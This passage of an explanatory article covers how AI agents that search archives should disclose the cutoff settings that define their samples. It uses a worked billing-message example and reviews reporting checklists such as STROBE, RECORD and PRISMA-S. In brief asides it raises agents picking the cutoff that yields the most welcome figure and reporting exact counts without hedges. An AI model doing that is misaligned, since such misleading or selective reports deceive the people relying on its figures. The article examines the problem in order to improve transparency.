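# Disclosure of sample cutoffs in data analyses produced by AI agents

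## What a retrieved cohort is and which settings define it

Any statistic from a large archive depends on which records were used. Human analysts have traditionally selected the records and described their selection, well or badly, in a methods section. AI agents now do much of this work. An agent is a language model that plans steps, runs code or searches, reads the results and continues with little human direction. When a user asks for a figure, the agent searches a collection of records, keeps those that pass some cutoff, computes the figure from them and writes the report. Disclosure of sample cutoffs means stating in that report which settings determined the sample, so that a reader can judge the figure and, ideally, reproduce it.

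### From a question to a percentage

Suppose a company has 100,000 customer messages, and a manager asks an agent what share of the messages about billing express frustration. No field in the archive marks which messages are about billing, so the agent has to find them.

The agent starts by turning the question into a search query. It might search for the word "billing", for a list of words such as "invoice, charge, refund", or for a whole sentence describing a billing complaint. Each wording retrieves a different set of messages. The complaint wording tends to retrieve angry messages ahead of calm ones, which skews the sample toward anger before anyone has measured it.

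The search tool then scores each message against the query. One common method, semantic search, converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and scores each message by how close its list is to the query's. Scores usually fall off gradually, with no clean gap between messages about billing and the rest, so the tool needs a rule for where to stop. A similarity threshold t keeps every message m whose score s(m) ≥ t, so the number of messages kept depends on the data. A top-k rule keeps the k highest-scoring messages, whatever their scores, and somebody chooses k before looking at the data.

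The agent then filters the messages. It may drop those from before a certain date, automatic replies, messages in other languages and duplicates. If one customer wrote ten times about one invoice, the agent can count ten messages or one. It then reads the remaining messages, or as many as the tool returns per page and as fit into its context length, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. It labels each message as frustrated or not. (Labelling also involves judgement, but it affects the numerator of the percentage, not the sample.) If the manager wants the answer broken down by product, a minimum group size may remove products with few messages. Finally, the agent divides the count of frustrated messages by the total count and reports the percentage of billing messages that express frustration.

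In that sentence, "billing messages" means the messages returned by one particular combination of query, threshold, date window and page limit. The reader cannot see these settings, so the phrase reads like a category that exists in the archive.

### Cohorts, retrieved cohorts and cutoff parameters

The word "cohort" comes from medical research. In *Defining Cohorts*, a chapter in the handbook of the health-data network OHDSI, Kostka defines a cohort as the people who meet one or more inclusion criteria over some period. The term can also apply to conversations, documents or firms, so a cohort here is the set of records used to calculate a statistic. Kostka adds that a list of diagnosis codes is not a cohort, because someone must also specify how to use it, for example whether to count every occurrence of a code or only the first. A list of billing words also needs such rules before it can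 define a cohort.

A retrieved cohort is a set of records that an analyst or agent selects by searching a larger collection, rather than by sampling at random or using every record. A retrieved cohort of billing messages, for example, differs from the full set of billing messages in a direction that depends on the query and the cutoff. An ordinary margin of error does not cover that difference, because it accounts only for the chance variation in a random sample. The closest medical equivalent is what Kostka calls a probabilistic cohort definition, in which a model gives each patient a probability of belonging and a threshold decides who is included. A similarity score is weaker than such a probability because it measures closeness to a query, and how closeness relates to belonging may not have been checked.

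*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct answer to a counting question as the set of all entities in a collection that satisfy every condition in the question. This requires finding every match, whereas most retrieval systems are designed to find a few good passages from which to answer a question. A fixed top-k window, which keeps only the k highest-ranked passages, suits that purpose but undercounts when more than k passages are relevant. On the paper's benchmark, general-purpose agent frameworks running on GPT-4o-mini had a recall of between 2.6 and 4.4 per cent, meaning that they retrieved that share of the relevant passages. The paper's own method, designed for completeness, reached 21 per cent with the same model and 49 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. These models are now old and stronger ones presumably do better, but even the best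 of these results left about half of the relevant passages out of the count.

Any setting that affects which records enter the cohort is a cutoff parameter. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include settings that nobody would call a cutoff in conversation, such as the number of results a tool returns per page, because they remove records as effectively as a date limit does.

### The families of cutoff parameters

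Seven families cover most cases. They differ in who sets them, and the table gives the usual arrangement, from which particular systems depart.

| Family | Who usually sets it | When someone else does |
|---|---|---|
| Query wording | The agent, working from the user's question | The user supplies an exact search string |
| Similarity threshold or top-k | A default in the search software | The agent passes its own value, where the tool accepts one |
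| Date window | The user, if the question names a period | The agent picks a period, or takes whatever the archive holds |
| Exclusion and de-duplication rules | The agent, in the code it writes | An earlier data pipeline has already removed records |
| Minimum group size | A software default or the company's privacy rule | The agent drops groups it considers too small to compare |
| Tool limits (page size, context length) | A software default | The agent requests further pages or splits the work into batches |
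| Data version | A software default, normally the live copy | The user names a snapshot, a fixed and dated copy |

The designer of an agent's tools influences the query even when the agent writes it. *ScalableRAG* (2026) instructs its search agent to distrust a search with no matches and to try shorter strings, other spellings and broader patterns, at least three strategies in all, before concluding that something is absent. This is sensible advice, but it means that the final query is often the last of several the agent tried. The same instructions include a checklist for counting questions, which says the answer should be a single integer from the counting tool, without a hedge such as "at least". The integer is exact for the set that the search retrieved, but that set may be the wrong one, and without the hedge the reader has no hint of this.

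Agents also change thresholds and matching rules while they work. Zhu and colleagues give the example of counting the papers in a collection that apply to the legal domain. Their agent starts with keywords such as "legal" and "law", then loosens or tightens the matching to balance coverage against noise. It can return to an earlier state if it has filtered out too much. About 15 per cent of this system's errors came from wrong parameters in calls to its own tools, which set cutoffs that neither the user nor the designer intended.

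A date window can exclude many patients, even when it looks harmless. Kostka gives the example of a cohort of patients starting ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug. The definition requires 365 days of earlier records, to make it reasonably sure that a prescription is the patient's first, and excludes anyone with a shorter history. Kostka leaves the length of this look-back to the study team and notes that a team may relax a criterion that shrinks the cohort too much, so human analysts also adjust cutoffs after seeing the counts.

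Exclusions are easy to overlook because they aren't always labeled as exclusions. The software that Kostka describes has no separate category for them, so "exclude people with prior hypertension" becomes "include people with 0 occurrences of prior hypertension". In an agent's code, an exclusion can be a single line that discards rows with a missing date, which an analyst might think of as data cleaning. People also tend to treat a minimum group size as a privacy rule (a small group may identify individuals) or a statistical one (a small group gives an erratic percentage), but it changes the cohort if the agent computes the overall figure after removing the small groups.

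Tool limits and the data version are the settings most likely to go unnoticed, because often nobody chose them for that particular analysis. The version matters even for historical records. In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce a study of death rates among users of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. They worked under the same data licence as the original investigators but got a larger, older and sicker cohort, with a death rate higher by 13 to 16 per 100 person-years. Much of the difference arose because the data provider had later updated the data for earlier years, adding more patients from an older and sicker insured population and more information on deaths.

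### Four ways to get the same result again

A reader can check the billing percentage in several ways, most of which people call "reproducing" it. Gundersen notes in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity* that the term has no commonly agreed definition. For cutoffs, it is useful to distinguish four senses.

Computational reproducibility means getting the same result by rerunning the original code on the original data. In the billing case somebody would take the script that the agent wrote and run it on a snapshot of the archive. The written report hardly matters here, because, as Gundersen points out, code records the parameters and thresholds that reports tend to omit. The obstacle is usually access. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* drew a sample of 600 papers and found that the authors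 of only 144 made their data available. Of the 143 papers that the team could assess, it rated 53.6 per cent as precisely reproducible. (The test was a little looser than a pure rerun, since the team reconstructed some of the datasets from source data.)

Rerunning an agent's code is different from giving the agent the same prompt again, because the agent then writes new code and may choose new cutoffs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which gives language models a five-step analysis of a Canadian province's appointment records, notes that a conclusion from one run may not be enough to establish whether a difference is statistically significant.

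Independent reproducibility means getting the same result from the original data by following only the written description. Wang and colleagues tried this for 150 published medical studies. One of them, on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, required more than one confirming test result but didn't make clear when the tests had to take place relative to the diagnosis. It also omitted the codes that defined the diagnosis. The team filled the gaps with reasonable assumptions, and its cohort differed in size from the original by 26 per cent. A written list of cutoffs supports this sense of reproducibility more directly than the other three. Code is a poor substitute for the list. Wang and colleagues note that extracting a cohort can take thousands of lines of code, in which even experienced programmers struggle to find the decisions that matter.

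Replication means asking the same question of new data, such as next year's messages. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replication attempts for 274 positive claims from 164 papers; 151 of the claims (55.1 per cent) again showed a statistically significant result in the original pattern. Anyone replicating an analysis also needs the original cutoffs, if only to check that the new cohort is comparable with the old one.

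A result is robust if it survives other choices on the same data. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* refers to "justifiable alternative analyses", which for a retrieved cohort include using a slightly different threshold or query. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Of the reanalyses, 34 per cent gave the same result within a narrow tolerance, while 74 per cent reached the same conclusion. Another 24 per cent found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect.

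An analysis can be reproducible and still be misleading. For example, a script that searches for complaints when it should search for billing will return the same misleading percentage every time anyone runs it.

### Why agents enlarge an old problem

Incomplete reporting of samples is much older than language models, but agents change its scale and, perhaps more importantly, whether any person knows that a choice was made. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that human time and expertise used to limit the number of plausible analyses, which kept the volume at least partly manageable for peer review, and that agents reduce the effort of one more analysis towards zero. A landmark project on bias among football referees had 29 human teams analyse one dataset. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 agent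 analyses on three datasets, including the referee dataset, with a limit of 60 minutes per run. The agents decided how to clean the data and handle missing values without human oversight, and a second model audited the transcripts because Bertran and colleagues considered comprehensive human review impractical. Given the same data, hypothesis and target quantity, the agents reached sharply different conclusions. When an agent accepts a default top-k and passes its percentage to a manager, there may be nobody who knows about the cutoff and can answer a question about it a month later, as a human analyst who picked it could.

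Agents make data analyses easier to check as well as to produce. Dickerson and Lam (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, built an agent that reproduced 77.4 per cent of 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. They then had agents try defensible alternatives to the papers' analytic choices, and flagged potentially consequential choices in 9.5 per cent of the fully reproduced findings. Those papers came with a described method and the data needed to reproduce them, but an agent often reports a percentage to a manager without either.

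The obvious remedy is a cutoff statement, a part of the report that lists the cutoff parameters, their values, who or what set them, and when. Medical researchers already have a version of this. *Reporting to Improve Reproducibility and Facilitate Validity Assessment for Healthcare Database Studies* calls for investigators to report what they actually did to define the study population, rather than what they had planned. For agents, three questions remain open. The first is what the statement must contain, given that half the settings may be defaults the agent never touched. The second is whether an independent reader can rebuild the cohort from the statement, and whether it matches what the agent ran. The third is which problems it leaves unsolved, especially when someone has tried many cutoffs and accurately disclosed the one that gave the most welcome figure.

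## How a cutoff changes the reported figure

The manager in the billing example received one percentage. If the agent had stopped searching the archive slightly earlier or later, it would have reported a different percentage, and the difference could have been large.

### From text to a ranked list

Semantic search compares vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network called an embedding model produces. The search software converts every message into a vector in advance and stores the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the software converts it with the same model and compares its vector with those in the index.

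The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query q and a message m:

cos(q, m) = Σ qᵢmᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σmᵢ²)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, with two-number vectors, a query (3, 4) and a message (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the same query and a message (4, −3) score 0. Doubling the first message to (8, 6) leaves its score at 0.96, because only direction affects the score. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

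The software then sorts all 100,000 messages by score and applies the cutoff to the sorted list.

### Where to cut the list

Two measures describe how good a cut is:

precision = relevant records retrieved / all records retrieved

recall = relevant records retrieved / all relevant records in the collection

Lowering a similarity threshold can only add records, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, since records with lower similarity scores tend to be less relevant. The analyst can estimate precision by reading some of the retrieved records, but recall also depends on relevant records that the search did not retrieve.

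A top-k rule fixes the number of records in advance, regardless of how many are relevant. *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026) describes a system that finds patient cohorts in published papers and keeps the 50 highest-ranked titles and abstracts for each query, as a compromise between coverage and the computing required. If a collection holds n relevant records, precision cannot exceed n/k when k is larger than n, and recall cannot exceed k/n when k is smaller than n. In an archive with 2,000 billing messages, a top-50 rule finds at most 2.5 per cent of them, and at least half of the messages a top-4,000 rule returns are not about billing.

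An early benchmark shows how badly a fixed cutoff can work for rare conditions. In *ACR*, Thai, Ardulov and colleagues (2024) split the records of 1,436 cancer patients into 472,861 passages. Their simplest system found the 1,000 passages closest to the query and returned every patient whose records contained one of them. Precision, the share of returned patients who qualified, was 61.6 per cent when at least 50 patients qualified, 10.7 per cent when between 10 and 49 did, and 1.1 per cent when fewer than 10 did. The last figure pools the queries and the other two average over them, so the comparison is approximate. Another 42 queries matched no patient, but the system's cutoff still returns 1,000 passages for each.

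Newer embedding models would presumably rank the right passages higher, but they cannot raise the ceiling of n/k. Some later systems apply the limit differently. *CohortFlow* (2026) sets a separate passage limit for each patient, with no shared cap, and a language model then judges each patient's passages against the criterion. Adding patients to the database therefore does not change the evidence kept for existing patients, as long as the query, data, models and settings stay the same. Under a shared limit of 1,000 passages, new patients could push existing ones out of the cohort.

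### A threshold belongs to one embedding model

Unlike a top-k rule, a similarity threshold adapts to the number of relevant records, but its value is meaningful only for the model that produced the scores. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six widely used embedding models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5 per cent of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 per cent of the pairs with one model and 84.5 per cent with another. Precision, the share of accepted pairs that people had rated at least 0.8, was 73.4 per cent with the first model and 29.0 per cent with the second.

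Training pushes each model's vectors into a narrow region of the space, so even unrelated texts score fairly high, and how high depends on the model. For three of the six models, pairs that scored near 0.8 had an average human rating between 0.70 and 0.76. For two others, the average was about 0.2, meaning people saw little resemblance.

The models agreed much more on order than on values. Their rankings of the pairs matched the human rankings about equally well, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, so a change of model affects a top-k rule less than it affects a threshold. But any two models disagreed 8 to 15 per cent of the time about which of two sentence pairs was more similar, so records close to the cutoff can still change places.

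Tacheny fits a curve for each model that converts its scores to the human scale. After correction, a threshold of 0.8 gave a precision between 78.9 and 85.9 per cent with every model. However, the corrected scale depends on the ratings used to fit it, and the tests compared pairs of sentences, whereas an agent often compares a short query with a long document. A simpler option is to set a separate threshold for each model. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), which looks for similar pieces of program code, tries 200 thresholds per model and picks the highest one that keeps every pair accepted by four other checks. It reports a 1.73-fold spread across models and therefore rejects a single threshold for all of them.

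If an agent reports "similarity of at least 0.80" without naming the embedding model, readers can tell very little about how strict its search was.

### The billing percentage at three thresholds

The numbers in this example are invented. Of the 100,000 messages, 2,000 are about billing, and 500 of those express frustration, so the correct answer to the manager's question is 25 per cent, though nobody at the company knows this. The agent runs its search with one of three thresholds, and the example assumes that it labels frustration without error.

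| Threshold | Retrieved | About billing | Frustrated | Precision | Recall | Reported share frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 400 | 400 | 180 | 100% | 20% | 45% |
| 0.70 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 355 | 92% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 585 | 48% | 95% | 15% |

Precision at 0.70, for example, is 1,100 / 1,200, and recall is 1,100 / 2,000.

At a threshold of 0.80, every retrieved message is about billing, but the reported share of frustrated messages is still 20 points too high because the agent worded its query like a complaint, which put angry messages at the top of the list. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 adds 700 billing messages, of which only 170 are frustrated, and 100 messages about other topics. At 0.60, the search finds nearly all the billing messages, including 480 of the 500 frustrated ones, but it also retrieves 2,100 messages about other topics, such as deliveries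 and passwords. Only 105 of those (5 per cent) are frustrated, which lowers the reported share to 15 per cent.

A conventional margin of error misleads readers further, because it shrinks as the sample grows. At the 95 per cent level, it is about 5 points either side at a cutoff of 0.80 and about 1 point at 0.60. The report based on 4,000 messages would therefore look the most precise of the three despite being 10 points off. At some cutoff between 0.70 and 0.60, the agent would report 25 per cent, but from a sample that leaves out some billing messages and includes many others that don't belong.

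If the manager had asked for a count instead of a percentage, the answers would have been 180, 355 and 585, when the true figure was 500. Low recall directly reduces a count, but a percentage can still be accurate despite it.

### When the estimate is biased

The example follows a general pattern. Let p be the true share with the trait among all relevant records, a the share among the relevant records retrieved, b the share among the irrelevant records retrieved, and P the precision. Then:

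reported share = P × a + (1 − P) × b

error = (a − p) + (1 − P) × (b − a)

The term a − p measures how far the retrieved billing messages differ from billing messages in general. It is zero if relevant records with the trait are as likely to be retrieved as those without it. In that case, even a recall of 20 per cent would have little effect on a percentage, since the retrieved messages would resemble a random sample and any error would be due to chance. The term equals the covariance between the trait and retrieval among relevant records, divided by recall, so the same covariance produces a larger error when the search finds fewer of those records.

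The rest of the error comes from irrelevant records that pass the cutoff. It depends on how many pass and how much their rate differs from that of the relevant records. In the billing example, the first part of the error is +20 points at a cutoff of 0.80, about +7 at 0.70, and roughly 0 at 0.60. The part from irrelevant records is 0, about −2, and roughly −11 points at the same cutoffs.

An estimate is biased when the trait being measured is related to the retrieval score, or when the sample includes irrelevant records with a different rate of that trait, unless the two errors cancel out. The same sample can be adequate for one question and poor for another. For example, a search for billing complaints would distort an estimate of how common frustration is, but it might give a reasonable estimate of the share of billing messages sent on a Monday.

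### A language model as the judge of each record

Many systems add a second stage, in which a language model judges whether each retrieved record meets a written criterion, such as "the message concerns a charge, an invoice or a refund". A perfect judge would remove the irrelevant records, which would eliminate the second part of the error. Of the 4,000 messages retrieved at 0.60, it would keep the 1,900 about billing, of which 25.3 per cent are frustrated. It would keep all 400 messages retrieved at 0.80, so the agent would still report 45 per cent. The judge is most useful after a loose threshold, but it also costs the most to run there because it has to read ten times as many messages.

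Real judges also reject some qualifying records. When Thai and colleagues had GPT-4 give a yes-or-no answer for each retrieved patient, precision rose in all three groups of queries. In the group with the fewest qualifying patients, it rose from 1.1 to 17.9 per cent, but recall fell from 79 to 50 per cent. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably reject fewer qualifying patients, but no judge can add a patient whom the search did not retrieve.

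A written criterion works as a cutoff even though it contains no number, and its strictness depends on the model applying it. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, used language models to look for contradictions within companies' privacy policies, such as a promise not to sell personal data in a policy that elsewhere describes sharing it with advertisers. Three models read the same 293 pairs of statements under the same instructions. Google's model found a contradiction in 6.5 per cent of them, Anthropic's in 13.0 per cent and OpenAI's in 16.4 per cent. Requiring two of the three models to agree gave 32 contradictions at 15 companies, and requiring all three gave 12 at 8 companies. The instructions also told the models not to count statements about different products as contradictory, but they sometimes did. The models produced the study's findings and did not choose its sample, but models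 that choose records can differ in strictness in the same way. Replacing the model can therefore change the sample while the criterion in the report stays the same.

### Measured effects of moving a threshold

Brackin also measured how the results change with the similarity threshold. The system paired each promise in a policy with descriptions of practice in the same policy. It used a smaller model to flag pairs that might conflict, and sent a pair to the three judges only if the cosine similarity of its statements was at least 0.50. Brackin chose 0.50 after preliminary work on the same policies and had no separate set to test it on. The table shows the effect of a stricter threshold on 123 policies gathered in 2026 and 115 gathered in 2015.

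| Threshold | 2026: contradictions / pairs judged | 2026: companies affected | 2015: contradictions / pairs judged | 2015: companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 / 293 (10.9%) | 15 | 79 / 663 (11.9%) | 42 |
| 0.55 | 19 / 168 (11.3%) | 12 | 53 / 394 (13.5%) | 28 |
| 0.60 | 8 / 89 (9.0%) | 6 | 35 / 206 (17.0%) | 22 |
| 0.65 | 4 / 34 (11.8%) | 4 | 19 / 98 (19.4%) | 11 |
| 0.70 | 2 / 11 (18.2%) | 2 | 8 / 41 (19.5%) | 4 |

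In the 2026 collection, the share of judged pairs that the panel confirmed as contradictions barely changes until the last row, which rests on 11 pairs. In the 2015 collection, it rises steadily from 11.9 to 19.5 per cent, as expected if closely matched statements are more likely to conflict. The number of affected companies is a count, and it falls sharply in both collections as the threshold rises. In the 2026 collection, the reported share of companies that contradict themselves is 12.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.50 and 1.6 per cent at 0.70.

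The table has no results for pairs below 0.50 because the judges did not see them in the original run. In August 2026 Brackin ran the system again with newer models and had the judges read every flagged pair, whatever its similarity. (Reading a sample from below the cutoff takes less work and gives similar information.) In the 2026 collection, the share of companies affected was 13.0 per cent with the old threshold and 20.3 per cent without it. In the 2015 collection, after a correction for misclassified statements, the share was 25.2 per cent with the threshold and 40.9 per cent without it, and over 60 per cent of the contradictions came from pairs below the threshold. Those pairs were about as likely to be contradictions as the pairs above it, so the threshold discarded findings without making the remaining ones much more reliable. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts against human experts,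 so the figures are better evidence of how much the threshold matters than of how often companies contradict themselves.

A threshold can also change which option ranks first. In *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding*, Yoon and Lee (2026) tested methods for tailoring a research request to the person making it. They counted a user's need as covered if its cosine similarity to something in the rewritten request was at least 0.55. This threshold is used for scoring rather than retrieval, but the arithmetic is the same. As the threshold rose from 0.45 to 0.70, their own method's coverage score, which weights needs by importance, fell from 0.78 to 0.04. Their method scored highest at 0.55, the threshold used for the main results, but a rival method scored higher at each of the other five thresholds tested. Readers can see this because Yoon and Lee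 print the whole table and say that they do not claim superiority across the range.

### How much the sample varies between runs

The best measurement here suggests that the retrieved sample barely changes between runs when the settings stay the same. In *Temporal Evidence Allocation for Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval*, Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan (2026) had a language model reconstruct the course of illness of 20 cancer patients from their records. They fixed the index, the embeddings and the wording of 13 queries, and ran each version of the system three times. They measured the overlap between runs by dividing the number of records that both runs retrieved by the number that either run retrieved, so identical sets score 1. The overlap was between 0.9999 and 1.

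The reconstructed dates were less stable. When two runs both dated an event, such as the start of a treatment, the dates were within 30 days of each other in 86 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the version. The retrieved records were nearly identical between runs, so most of the variation must have come from the model writing its answer. An analyst who gets a different figure on a second run with frozen settings should therefore suspect the labelling or the writing before the search.

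Changing the retrieval rule had a larger effect on what the system reported. The system filled in 39 per cent of the requested dates when it retrieved the 50 highest-scoring records per query, and 54 per cent when it retrieved up to 15 records from each of a series of overlapping three-month windows. The second rule also retrieved about ten times as many records, so the gain may come as much from the number of records as from their spread over time. Without an expert timeline for each patient, nobody can say how many of the extra dates were right.

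In a smaller pilot with five patients, Sahoo and colleagues removed about 10 per cent of the records from the index at random and searched again. The overlap with the original sets dropped to between 0.79 and 0.82. Much of that drop is expected from any top-k search. If a tenth of the records in a top-k set are removed and replaced with records from further down the list, the old and new sets share 0.9k of 1.1k distinct records, an overlap of 0.82. A search with a similarity threshold would not replace the lost records, so the overlap would be about 0.90. A top-k cohort is therefore more sensitive to changes in the underlying data, even when those changes are unrelated to the question.

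These runs all used the same queries, but an agent normally writes its own and can make errors in turning a user's words into a search. Song, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *GDC Cohort Copilot*, measured such errors for a tool that turns a plain-language description into filters for a US cancer database, such as a disease type or an age range. The system has no similarity score, and a case either passes the filters or doesn't. The tool's filters retrieved exactly the right cases for 70.2 per cent of 2,000 test descriptions. Average recall was 0.855, and average overlap with the correct cohort, measured as in the clinical study, was 0.832.

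The averages do not show that the tool tended to return either the right cohort or a substantially wrong one, with less of the gradual drift that a similarity threshold produces. An exact match has an overlap of 1, so the other 30 per cent of descriptions must have had an average overlap of only about 0.44 (counting filters that the database could not run as zero). The underlying model was small and old even in 2025, and a language model had written the test descriptions from existing filters, so the rate for a current agent and a real user could be better or worse. The tool shows its chosen filters as ticked boxes, which the user can correct before exporting the cohort.

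## What a statement of cutoffs has to contain

The ticked boxes in GDC Cohort Copilot serve as a short cutoff statement because they show every filter used to select the cases. An agent running a semantic search uses more settings and usually shows none of them. Epidemiologists, librarians and machine-learning researchers have written checklists for reporting how they select their samples, and together these cover most of what an agent's statement needs. The gaps are mostly where the checklists were written as if a person made the choices.

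### The selection rule and the counts

STROBE, the most general of these checklists, applies to observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happened to people without assigning them a treatment. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains its 22 items one by one. Item 6 requires the eligibility criteria and the sources and methods of selecting participants. Item 13 requires the number of people at each stage, from those potentially eligible to those analysed, with reasons for any losses. An attrition table, which shows how many records remain after each inclusion or exclusion rule, meets that requirement. Because STROBE has to suit observational studies of every kind, it doesn't cover how a computer selects records from an archive.

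RECORD extends STROBE to data collected for another purpose, such as hospital billing records, so it fits customer messages more closely. In item 6.1 of *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement*, Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues (2015) ask authors to list the codes or algorithms that identified the study population, or to explain why they can't. Their example of good reporting is a study of inflammatory bowel disease in Ontario. A child who had had a bowel endoscopy entered the cohort after four outpatient contacts or two hospital stays for the disease within three years, while a child without an endoscopy needed seven contacts or three stays. Anyone with similar records could apply that rule. For a retrieved cohort, the equivalent is the query, the embedding model and the threshold.

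A statement of cutoffs has to give the rule used to select the sample, because a named condition can be defined in many ways. *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status* cites a review in which the definitions of rheumatoid arthritis ranged from a single diagnosis code to a set of nine. "Messages about billing" could be defined at least as variously.

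Item 6.2 concerns validation, which means comparing the rule's selections with a reference such as patients' charts. The measures are sensitivity and positive predictive value, which are called recall and precision in retrieval. Authors should state whether the rule has been validated and, if so, whether the validation used a different population, because codes can perform differently elsewhere. Similarly, a similarity threshold that worked well on one company's messages may not work as well on another's.

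Under another RECORD item, 12.1, a report should state how much of the database the investigators could access. In one of the examples, the licence for a British general-practice database limited the project to 100,000 individuals, so the researchers had to change their study design to find enough cancer cases. A page limit in an agent's search tool is a similar constraint. Under items 12.2 and 13.1, the report should also describe data cleaning, including the handling of duplicates, and any filtering by data quality or availability.

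Under RECORD's guidance on linking databases, authors should report the threshold above which two records count as a match. This is its closest equivalent to reporting a similarity threshold. RECORD has no field for the embedding model or the search index.

### The data version and the order of the steps

A later checklist from two international societies, ISPE and ISPOR, covers the data in more detail. *Reporting to Improve Reproducibility and Facilitate Validity Assessment for Healthcare Database Studies* compiled it by listing every point in five software systems for building medical cohorts where an investigator had to choose or enter something. After the first two comprehensive systems, the others added no new items. A company could list its own cutoff parameters the same way, by going through every argument and default value in the search tool its agent uses.

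The resulting checklist includes the date on which the provider extracted the data, any sampling the provider did first, the cleaning rules, the exact codes and the software version. It also includes the order of the exclusions, which can change who ends up in the cohort. Suppose a customer wrote in December 2025 and again in March 2026. An agent that keeps each customer's first message, and then keeps only messages from 2026, drops this customer. If it applies the date rule first, it keeps the March message.

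A study that defines a condition by the code 410.x1 should also state whether x can stand for a missing digit or only for a digit from 0 to 9. A similar question arises when an agent searches for "invoic*", but the checklist mainly concerns coded records and leaves the extraction of information from free text to other guidance.

REFORMS, a set of 32 questions for studies that use machine learning, separates the population that a claim is about (question 1a) from the set that the sample came from (3b), and question 3g calls for a justification for treating one as representative of the other (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, *REFORMS checklist template*). In the billing example, the claim is about all billing messages, the set is the archive, and the sample is whatever passed the threshold. Question 3e requires the number of distinct individuals as well as the number of rows, since 10,000 rows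 may describe only 5,000 patients. Question 4a covers exclusions and the reasons for them, and 2a and 2b cover the exact versions of the data and code. REFORMS also covers the range of settings the researchers tried and how they picked the final ones, but only for the model they are evaluating, not for a search that chose the sample.

### The search as it ran

A cutoff statement should give each setting its own line, since an agent filling in a single field called "search settings" could stop after the first one. The 2009 PRISMA checklist for systematic reviews, which try to find all the research on a question, had three items on searching, and compliance was low. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) suggests that authors may have ticked off an item with several parts after completing only one of them. It divides the search into 16 items instead.

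Item 8 requires the search strategy "copied and pasted exactly as run". Other items cover the date of the last search, the number of records from each source, the method and software for removing duplicates, and any limits, with a justification. If there were no limits, authors have to say so, because a reader could not otherwise tell whether a limit had gone unreported. Item 1 requires authors to name the platform as well as the database. At least ten platforms offer the medical database MEDLINE, and they search it differently. In semantic search, the embedding model and index are the equivalent of the platform.

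Under the PRISMA-S guidance, review teams that screen a truncated list of search results should also report the limit and the reason for it. Google displays no more than 1,000 results, and some teams set a lower limit. In one report that Rethlefsen and colleagues quote, the team screened the first 20 results of a Google search in June 2017, which is a top-k rule with k = 20.

### What agents add

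Several groups are adapting checklists to language models. The closest to an agent's work is PRISMA-trAIce, a checklist for reviews that use AI as a tool. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, Moenck and colleagues, 2025) introduces it. The checklist covers the model's name and version, the full prompts and how the team revised them, settings such as classification thresholds, and departures from the protocol. Its flow diagram separates records the AI excluded from those people excluded. Holst and colleagues adapted the items from existing guidelines without a formal consensus process or a user study, and they present the checklist as a proposal.

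Two other guideline extensions are less advanced or less relevant. According to Holst and colleagues, the planned PRISMA-AI extension was still unpublished in December 2025 and mainly concerns reviews of research about AI. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol for extending a checklist for qualitative research to language models.

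Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, goes further in documenting the steps before the final analysis, proposing a form that researchers complete before running experiments on agents. The agents in these experiments are subjects rather than analysts, but most of the fields also apply to analyses that agents produce. Researchers give the exact model identifier and the date of access, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. They also give the exact prompts, the retry limits and, for studies with retrieval, the document collection and the rules for filtering and ranking. They report how many prompts they tried beforehand and whether early results influenced the design. Vaccaro notes that a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have done nothing wrong, but may also have settled on the one that produced the expected pattern.

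A statement also needs the number of complete runs, because agents using the same model can get different results on the same task. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, gave the same 20 data-analysis tasks to 106 agents built on nine models. When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19 per cent of pairs. An agent that ran an analysis four times and reported one result should therefore disclose the other three runs.

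None of these checklists has an item for who or what chose each setting's value, and when. With a human author, the source is usually obvious, but an agent's settings can come from several sources. Somebody may have chosen the value before the search, after seeing how many records it returned, or after seeing the percentage. It is fairly ordinary to adjust a threshold because it returned only nine messages, but readers should be suspicious if it was adjusted because the percentage looked too high. The agent can report a software default only if the tool returns it along with the results, so disclosure depends partly on whoever builds the tool.

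### A complete statement for the billing example

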